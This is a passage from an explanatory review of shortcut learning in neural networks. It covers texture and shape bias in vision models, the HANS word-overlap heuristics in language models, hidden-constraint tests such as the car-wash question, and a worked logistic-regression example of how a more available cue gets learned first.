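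Running a BagNet on the shuffled pictures would help decide between these explanations, but none of the 12 networks was a BagNet. A BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts, so any drop in its performance would have to come from the cuts and joins.

### The same pieces, two animals

To test global shape without damaging the pictures, Doshi and colleagues generated visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

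A diffusion model generated the pairs by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the model computed one change to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, and the program combined the two. All the animals appear in black paint on a grey background, so no animal has a texture of its own. The main test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal.

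A model scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair:

configural shape score = 100 × (pairs with both pictures right) / (all pairs)

Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A model that used the pieces but ignored their order would give the same answer for both pictures, so it would score 0.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, and two with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet got very different scores:

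| Model | Training | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labelled images | 76.35 | 23.61 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 74.96 | 77.78 |

Both are vision transformers of the same size. The first recognised both animals in 17 of the 72 pairs, and the second in 56. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can recognise an object by the arrangement of its parts. A ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. The best models, trained on captions or unlabelled images, came close to human performance.

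Scoring by pairs makes the weaker models look worse than scoring single pictures would. If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, a model that scored 23.61% on pairs would recognise about 49% of the individual pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. So the first transformer probably makes some use of the arrangement.

SigLIP may also have had other advantages. It learned from a huge collection of captioned images, presumably including many paintings of animals. It also answered by matching each picture to the names of the nine animals, whereas the ImageNet-trained model had to use ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which the researchers then grouped. But Doshi and colleagues argue that the painted style can't be the main problem, because even low-scoring models can recognise single anagram pictures.

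A comparison among transformers trained on labelled images is less open to this objection. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position in the picture. Doshi and colleagues tested five variants that represent the positions of the pieces relative to one another, and these scored between 39% and 53%. Changing how a model represents position was therefore enough to double its score, without training on captions.

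The pieces in a pair are identical, but the joins between them differ, so a model could in principle find local clues there. BagNets should be good at finding such clues because many of their patches cross the joins. They scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that the joins provide few useful clues. The researchers repeated the whole test with 1,440 pairs, and the scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones (0.99).

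### Distant parts of the picture

To find out how the better models solve the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues interfered with attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pass information between patches of an image. They used DINOv2-B/14, a model trained on unlabelled images, which scored 61.11% and divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches.

The researchers limited which patches each patch could draw on, one layer at a time. In one condition, it could draw only on patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only on patches further away than that. Allowing only nearby patches lowered the score sharply, most of all in the middle layers, while allowing only distant ones made little or no difference.

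However, at most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of any patch, so the first condition cut off about 95% of the patches and the second only about 5%. It's not surprising that the first did more harm. The comparison with the standard ViT-B/16 is better evidence. The same restriction to nearby patches disrupted that model less, so the model that was better at anagrams depended more on exchanging information across the picture.

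Another test measured how similarly a model represents different pictures. The last layer of ResNet-50 represented two pictures made from the same pieces more similarly than two pictures of the same animal. The same was true of the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring model trained with captions, but its last layers represented the pictures of the same animal more similarly. In those last layers, sharing pieces did not make the representations of two different animals any more similar.

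### Shape bias and robustness

Doshi and colleagues found that three training methods raised a network's shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on its configural shape score. The first method uses pictures with misleading textures, the second uses images altered to fool the network (adversarial training), and the third switches off all but the strongest signals in each layer.

This is possible because shape bias is relative. A network that gets worse at using texture will choose shape more often when the two conflict, even if it is no better at recognising shapes. The shape it follows may also be just a short stretch of outline. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture influenced a ResNet-50 trained on misleading textures, they often found small fragments instead of the whole object. Across all 86 models, shape bias and the configural shape score had a correlation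 of 0.64, so the two measures overlap but are not interchangeable.

Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that relying on shape makes networks more robust, since noise or bad weather disturbs a surface more than an outline. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50s with the same design but different training. They compared each network's shape bias with its accuracy on four kinds of test:

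- On ordinary ImageNet photographs, networks with a higher shape bias did worse, with no clear exceptions.
- On corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, a higher shape bias did not predict better results.
- On sketches, cartoons and other renditions, it went with moderately better results, but only among networks without adversarial training.
- On images altered to fool the network, the best results came from adversarially trained networks with a shape bias of about 50%.

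The third result makes sense because sketches don't have the textures of photographs. The first suggests that texture helps on the standard ImageNet test, so a network that stops using it loses accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that these are only correlations. Still, a training method that raises shape bias can't be assumed to make a network more robust in general.

The configural shape score looks like a better predictor than shape bias. Doshi and colleagues report that it has a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and 0.76 with reliance on the object instead of its background, compared with 0.32. However, their 86 models differ in design, size and training data. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many similar correlations disappeared when they compared only networks with the same design. The models best at anagrams may be robust for other reasons,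 such as having been trained on far more images.

### Vision-language models and silhouettes

Training with language seems to reduce reliance on local cues. CLIP came closest to people in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, and SigLIP did well on the anagrams. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance also made ordinary image classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape in a cue-conflict test. But results so far are mixed for vision-language models, which combine a large language model with an image encoder that is often itself trained with language.

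Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, tested 26 such models on full-colour pictures and on silhouettes of the same objects. The hardest set consists of 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures that each have a name. The commercial models got these percentages right:

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 53.1 | 82 |
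| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 30.0 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 | 23.0 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.9 | 7.9 | 17 |

Baranwal and colleagues' table shows large differences between the models, although they describe a severe collapse across all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named more than half of 1,160 creatures from their outlines alone. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy barely fell, but it recognised far fewer creatures to begin with.

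They also conclude that larger models do no better than smaller ones, because open models with 1 to 26 billion parameters all got about 1 to 5% of the silhouettes right. But the open models recognised only 4.8% of the Pokémon on average even in full colour, so their silhouette results are weak evidence of how well they perceive shape.

Losses on the other sets of pictures depended on the objects. Across 16 open models, average accuracy fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on a selection of ImageNet categories, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on thin objects, whose outlines show most of their visible detail. A silhouette removes the background and an object's colour, texture and internal lines, so a large loss doesn't show which of these the model needed. The silhouettes were also at most 200 pixels across, and the researchers acknowledge that the low resolution may have caused some of the errors.

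### Tests without useful local cues

In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) designed a test in which local details don't help. Its pictures are computer-generated, maze-like patterns of three kinds, which differ in topology. Topology covers properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether the parts of a figure are connected and how many holes it has. A small piece of a picture generally doesn't reveal these properties. The question and its five options are always the same, so the wording gives no clue to the answer. Three of the options are each correct for a third of the pictures, and the other two are never correct.

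Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the easiest version, which had 300 pictures. Their accuracy ranged from 12% for o3 to 33.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guessing among all five options would score 20%, and always choosing the same valid option would score 33.3%. Each model gave nearly the same mix of answers to all three kinds of picture, so its choices evidently did not depend on what the picture showed.

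Zhou and colleagues also report that models with stronger reasoning did worse, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. The scores only weakly support this explanation. If a model's answers don't depend on the picture, its score depends only on which letters it tends to choose, and o3 did worst because it strongly favored an option that was never correct.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models in November 2026. The benchmark has 2,813 pictures in which a viewer has to combine scattered cues into a whole. Some show an animal only as a pattern of typed symbols or sparse black and white spots. Others hide a word in a landscape, show a number in coloured dots, or cover parts of some lettering.

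The models identified the target in 18.7% of these pictures on average, and the best model reached 29.7%. Seven people who saw a sample of the pictures scored 66.4%. On 800 ordinary photographs of animals, the models averaged 78.4%. The pictures made of symbols and spots come from those same photographs, so an inability to recognise the animals can't explain why the models failed on those pictures.

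The gap between models and people probably overstates the difference in their perception. Pu and colleagues removed pictures that people could not recognise, but applied no such filter for models. They also gave no credit for describing only the more obvious content. For one picture of cats that hides a written message, a model that mentioned only the cats was marked wrong. Some failures may therefore reflect how a model interpreted the question. Other items, such as recognising a Chinese idiom from characters fused into one, need knowledge as well as perception.

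The researchers also turned the idea into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. People solved 66% of its 16 challenges on average, and three vision-language models solved 21%. The trial was small, but it suggests that the difficulty is not limited to one way of asking the question.

Success on one test of global perception doesn't guarantee success on another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 15 image encoders and 30 larger models on two ways people group what they see: completing a broken outline (closure) and putting similar things together (similarity). Models that grouped things as people do in one task did not reliably do so in others. A high score on visual anagrams is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise animals by the arrangement of their parts, but weaker evidence that it can follow a maze or find a hidden word.

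## Word overlap and other cues that conflict with meaning

A pair of sentences that share their words but not their meaning is the language counterpart of a cat with elephant skin. "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though the two sentences contain the same words. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly conclude that it does, so the pair helps distinguish that model from one that tracks who visited whom.

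### The three heuristics in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used such pairs to build an NLI test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a model might use to decide that a premise implies a hypothesis:

| Heuristic | The premise implies any hypothesis that is... | Pair where this works | Pair where this fails |
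|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
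| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. A program generated the items from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs per template. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so a model that relied on lexical overlap would always answer "entailment", which is correct for exactly half of the items. The researchers chose words that make sense as either subject or object. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because it is absurd, but it couldn't reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" for that reason.

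MNLI, the usual training set, favors these heuristics. Among its 392,702 training pairs, the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label for 2,158 and the wrong one for only 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, like "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn to treat negation as an exception and otherwise keep the heuristic.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The best was BERT, a transformer similar to RoBERTa, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic gave the right answer:

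| Heuristic | Accuracy where it works (%) | Accuracy where it fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything rather than guessing, but these six figures still average 55%, about what guessing would produce. It correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses that repeated a clause introduced by a word like "if" or "unless", but none of those that swapped subject and object.

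People also make mistakes on HANS. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, though three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain BERT's lopsided errors.

### Training on counterexamples

These results show that BERT relied on the heuristics after training on MNLI, but not that it was unable to learn anything better. To test whether it could, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. So BERT could represent the difference between "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", but MNLI had contained too few examples to make it use that difference.

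One of the other models had no access to word order, much as a BagNet has no access to the arrangement of its patches. Because of this design, it correctly answered only 26% of the items where lexical overlap suggests the wrong answer, even with the extra training.

BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the 30 templates. The researchers therefore repeated the training five times, each time withholding a different six of the 30 sentence types, and tested the model on the types it hadn't seen. Some of BERT's results were as follows:

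| Withheld type | Correct answer | Trained on MNLI only (%) | Also trained on other HANS types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | no entailment | 0 | 100 |
| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" → "The lawyer saw the banker" | no entailment | 22 | 98 |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | no entailment | 39 | 8 |
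| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran" | no entailment | 50 | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | entailment | 100 | 3 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | entailment | 100 | 0 |

The training carried over to some new types, but part of the apparent success came from a new tendency to answer "no". The model rejected the clause after "unless" every time and the clause after "because" 97% of the time, so it evidently had not learned the difference between the two words. A similar problem affected the passive sentences in the last row. The training data still contained passives that did not entail their hypotheses, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to reject every hypothesis that followed a passive premise.

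On the 15 withheld sentence types where the heuristics fail, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56%, but on the 15 where they work, it fell from 97% to 73%. Overall accuracy on withheld types thus rose from 55% to 64%, a modest gain, much smaller than the jump to 100% suggests.

The researchers also tried a dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, which were not among the HANS templates. Where word overlap pointed to the wrong answer, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. The gain may have been smaller on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

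### A hundred training runs

The 0% on swapped sentences came from a single trained copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies on MNLI to see how much such results vary. The copies started from the same pretrained network and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that picks the label.

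Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but scores on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. On pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", scores ranged from 4% to 76%. Still, no copy got more than 4% right on passives where the heuristic fails, and even the best score on swapped sentences was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

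The MNLI scores could not reveal these differences because the competing rules disagree on so few MNLI items. Lexical overlap points to the wrong label in 261 of 392,702 training pairs, or 0.07%. If the proportion is the same in the 9,815 items used for testing, about 7 of them go against the heuristic. Getting all 7 wrong would lower a model's score by less than 0.1 percentage points, far less than the ordinary variation between runs. Because the training data also contains so few counterexamples, several rules fit it almost equally well, and chance details of a run can determine which one the model learns.

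Comparing the models' answers item by item would not have helped much either. On average, a pair of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI items. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 items right and the same 526 wrong.

A later analysis suggests that the copies had settled on different solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did well where word overlap is misleading were in different basins of the loss landscape from those that did badly. A basin is a region of network settings that all fit the training data well, and a model has to pass through settings that fit worse to get from one basin to another.

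A result from one trained model is therefore weak evidence about its design. If two models with different designs score 20 points apart on swapped sentences, the gap may come from random variation between training runs.

### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured reliance on word overlap by comparing the two halves of the lexical-overlap part of HANS:

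HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic works − accuracy where it fails

A model that always follows the heuristic has a HEUR of 100, and one that gets everything right has a HEUR of 0. The researchers trained each model six times on MNLI and reported the median results after one pass through the training data and after six:

| Model | Passes | MNLI (%) | Heuristic works (%) | Heuristic fails (%) | HEUR |
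|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

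RoBERTa large got 96% of these items right after six passes, with no training on HANS-style examples. The few counterexamples in MNLI were apparently enough for a larger, better-pretrained network trained on them several times. Between one pass and six, RoBERTa base gained 67 points on items where the heuristic fails, but its MNLI score again hardly changed, rising only 1.2 points.

A low HEUR doesn't always mean a model has learned to do the task. BERT base's HEUR fell from 93.7 to 18.5, slightly lower than RoBERTa base's 21.2. But its accuracy where the heuristic works also fell, from 97% to 62%, so its average accuracy was 53%, barely higher than before. It had mostly stopped following the heuristic without learning a good replacement.

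The benefit of size was also less consistent on another task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. The test includes pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Larger models had a lower HEUR in only two of the four comparisons, and the best model got only 42% of the items with misleading word overlap right. Bandel and colleagues are right that larger models relied less on overlap in NLI, but their claim that this was consistent across tasks is too strong.

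A larger model can still learn the heuristic if its training data is biased enough. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Llama-2-7B, which is about 20 times the size of RoBERTa large, on artificial NLI data in which complete word overlap always meant entailment. Its accuracy on the HANS items that contradict this rule dropped towards zero. They found no consistent drop when they used machine-written data without this deliberate bias.

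### Models that follow instructions

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight large language models on HANS items without fine-tuning them. The table shows some of the results, giving the percentage of correct answers first where the heuristic works and then where it fails.

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
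| GPT-4, instruction only | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 94 / 100 | 98 / 61 | 96 / 94 |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| Llama 2 70B, reasoning first | 74 / 70 | 70 / 45 | 72 / 25 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction only | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with swapped sentences and similar items but still made mistakes on subsequences. Asking it to reason first improved its results on constituents but worsened them on subsequences. Mistral's 96% is less impressive than GPT-4's 100% because Mistral also rejected nearly half of the hypotheses it should have accepted.

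Written reasoning can also contain the same error. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro concluded that the professor had recommended the bankers. Its explanation was that the two sentences were syntactically identical.

Yuan and colleagues report that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts, but their evidence is mixed. With three examples, Llama 2 70B did far worse than the 7B version on cases where the heuristics fail, but with instructions alone it did slightly better. GPT-4, presumably the largest model in the study, did best overall. In *Lost in Inference*, accuracy on HANS increased with size across the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. All three did poorly with no examples and much better with a few. The researchers found almost no HANS text in the training data of similar models they had built.

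In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with instructions alone. The BERT models they trained for comparison averaged 52% on HANS. Giving GPT-4o a text diagram of who does what to whom in each sentence raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model more likely to answer that there was no entailment. Someone who looked only at the HANS scores would have concluded that the diagrams helped GPT-4o understand the sentences.

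Small models can still do badly. Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion parameters, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

Word overlap can also affect the steps of a longer solution. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) added irrelevant statements to arithmetic problems and checked whether the models mentioned them in their reasoning. In one set of problems, GPT-4 mentioned an ordinary irrelevant statement 21% of the time and one that shared words with the question 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 36% and 67%. On simpler, artificial problems, GPT-4 almost never mentioned either kind.

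### Walking to the car wash

A misleading cue can also compete with a fact that the text leaves out. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models on the question, and only five answered correctly every time.

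Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the answer "drive" is also ambiguous evidence, because a model may have realised that the car must be at the car wash or may just favour driving. They therefore paired such questions with versions in which the hidden constraint doesn't apply, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

They first examined seven open models, using a score that compares the probabilities of the two answers:

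s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both washing the car and getting a coffee. If a model understood that the car has to be at the car wash, its score for that errand should be negative at every distance.

For both errands, the preference for walking faded as the distance grew, and the curves had similar shapes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. No model showed a flat line below zero. The need to bring the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models still preferred walking at 100 metres when the car was needed, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small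 shift was enough to change its answer to driving.

However, the researchers scored the answer words without letting the models write anything first, so the curves might look different for a model that reasons before answering. The correlation also compares the shapes of the two curves and not how steep they are, so a curve that fell only slightly could still correlate strongly with one that fell a lot.

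Li and colleagues then wrote 500 questions about other everyday situations and tested 14 models, this time letting them write out their answers. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint, the models were right 84% of the time on average, but only 62% when something had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. For other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service, they averaged 82 to 93%. In 19 situations that were each tested with the same cue at three strengths, accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one.

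### The hidden constraint in matched pairs

The most careful test, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a few words at most. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least four agreed on the best choice and the edit reversed it. Ten models chose between two options, seven times per question. The score, called selectivity, is the difference between two rates:

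S = share of constraint-respecting choices when the constraint applies − share of the same choices when it doesn't

A model that always recommends driving or always recommends walking therefore scores 0. The table gives results for six of the ten models, as percentages. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios in which something must be present at the destination.

| | Respects the constraint when it applies | Acts as if it applies when it doesn't | Selectivity | Respects it, presence scenarios only |
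|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 84 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 | 28 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 | – |

The best models' remaining errors were mostly the opposite of the car-wash mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually acted on one that had been removed. It would have ranked first of the ten models if only the questions with a constraint had been scored, but it ranked fourth for selectivity. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout made both kinds of mistake.

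Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint "nudges decisions rather than governing them". That describes the snap judgements of the seven open models well, but not the best results on CORE-100. DeepSeek V4 Pro's choices depended on the constraint about as much as the human raters' did. The figure for human dependence is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

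Asking models to think about the constraint rarely improved their selectivity. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis produced a statistically reliable gain, of 4 points. Another prompt told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With that prompt, the model acted on absent constraints 31 points more often and did no better on real ones. The diagrams had a similar effect on GPT-4o. They pushed the model towards one answer, which could look like better reasoning on a test where that answer was always correct.

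The researchers collected the CORE-100 answers in July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already chose correctly every time in the presence scenarios, so the leading models of late 2026 can probably handle the car-wash question too, though this is an extrapolation from older models. Their success may also partly reflect the question's fame, since the viral posts could have entered their training data. A model that had only memorised "drive" would still fail on the gift card question.

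## Training experiments on which cue a network learns

McCoy and colleagues largely stopped BERT from relying on word overlap by adding training examples in which overlap pointed to the wrong answer. In training experiments that develop this idea, the experimenter decides how well each cue predicts the answer in the training data, trains a network, and tests which cue it has learned. If only one cue predicts the answer, the result shows whether the network can learn that cue. If two cues predict it, a cue-conflict test shows which one the network follows.

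### ImageNet without its textures

Geirhos and colleagues ran such an experiment to test whether ResNet-50 had to rely on texture, as it did with the picture of a cat with elephant skin. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps most of its outline but has the texture of an unrelated painting.

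A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict test, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The researchers made the test pictures with a different style-transfer method, so the network can't have scored higher just by learning the quirks of one program.

They also trained BagNets on the new pictures to check whether small patches were still enough to identify the category. The table shows each network's top-5 accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

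| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

A BagNet using 9-pixel patches kept only 14% of its above-chance accuracy on the repainted images, while ResNet-50 kept 85%, so the repainting had removed most of the fine local cues. But a BagNet using 33-pixel patches kept 56%, so many larger local cues survived, perhaps including eyes and pieces of outline. These surviving cues may help explain why Doshi and colleagues found that training on misleading textures raised shape bias but hardly improved a network's ability to recognise animals by the arrangement of their parts.

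A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures got 60.2% top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for one with standard training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both repainted and ordinary pictures, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones, it reached 76.7% and located objects better than the standard network. Learning more about shape therefore didn't have to reduce accuracy, as long as the network could also learn real textures.

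### How cropping and blurring change the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the bias comes from the networks or their training data. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, with the shape as the correct answer in some runs and the texture in others.

One set showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. The comparison is fair because both tasks use the same 26 letters. The result shows that convolutional networks can learn a shape that extends across much of a picture, but not which cue they will learn when both are useful, as in ordinary photographs.

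The usual way of preparing those photographs for training favours texture. Programmers typically show the network a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. Such a crop may cut off most of a cat's outline but still show plenty of fur. When the researchers always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in three other networks.

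They then added other changes one after another, keeping random crops but eventually making them larger. The middle columns give the share of all cue-conflict pictures that ResNet-50 classified by shape and by texture.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | By shape (%) | By texture (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
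| Also with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Also with stronger changes and longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The share of images classified by shape more than tripled, so the higher shape bias didn't come only from worse recognition of textures. Accuracy on sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The network's design stayed the same, so a large part of the bias depends on how programmers present the pictures. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points on ordinary ImageNet, where texture is useful.

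Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that a bias toward texture is built into convolutional networks, because their filters respond to small patterns and later steps discard exact positions. Kayyam trained networks on small pictures of striped squares and dotted circles, so that either shape or texture was enough to get every answer right. When the networks were then tested on dotted squares and striped circles, they mostly classified them by texture.

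This doesn't contradict the experiment with letters, in which only one cue predicted the answer. But it is only weak evidence that convolution is the cause. Stripes and dots may be easier to tell apart than squares and circles in pictures 28 pixels wide. Kayyam also reports that texture alone consistently gave higher accuracy than shape alone, in a comparison that included a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for local patterns.

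### Predictivity and availability

A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish this from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. If a cue's sign indicates one of two labels, its predictivity is:

ρ = P(label = sign of the cue)

Availability has no single formula. The researchers made a cue more available by giving it a larger range of values or repeating it, and less available by transforming it in ways the network would have to undo.

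An invented example with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows why amplification matters. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. Feature x₁ is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. Feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and matches the label 99% of the time. Their errors are independent. The model gives the correct label this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

Training starts with both weights at 0, so p is 0.5 for every example. At each step, the training program changes each weight by a small step size multiplied by this quantity, the gradient with its sign reversed:

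gⱼ = average of (1 − p) × y × xⱼ

The factor 1 − p is the model's remaining error on an example. At the start:

- g₁ = 0.5 × 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 4.5
- g₂ = 0.5 × 1 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.49

With a step size of 0.05, the first step raises w₁ to 0.225 and w₂ to about 0.025. Feature x₁ now moves the model's score up or down by 2.25, while the more reliable x₂ moves it by only about 0.025.

Within roughly ten steps, the model has learned most of what it can from x₁. It gives the correct label a probability of about 95% when x₁ is right and about 5% when x₁ is wrong. The average remaining error has therefore dropped from 0.5 to about 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. This reduces g₂ to about 0.095 × 0.98 = 0.09, less than a fifth of its initial value. Most examples now contribute little to learning x₂, because the model already predicts their labels well from x₁.

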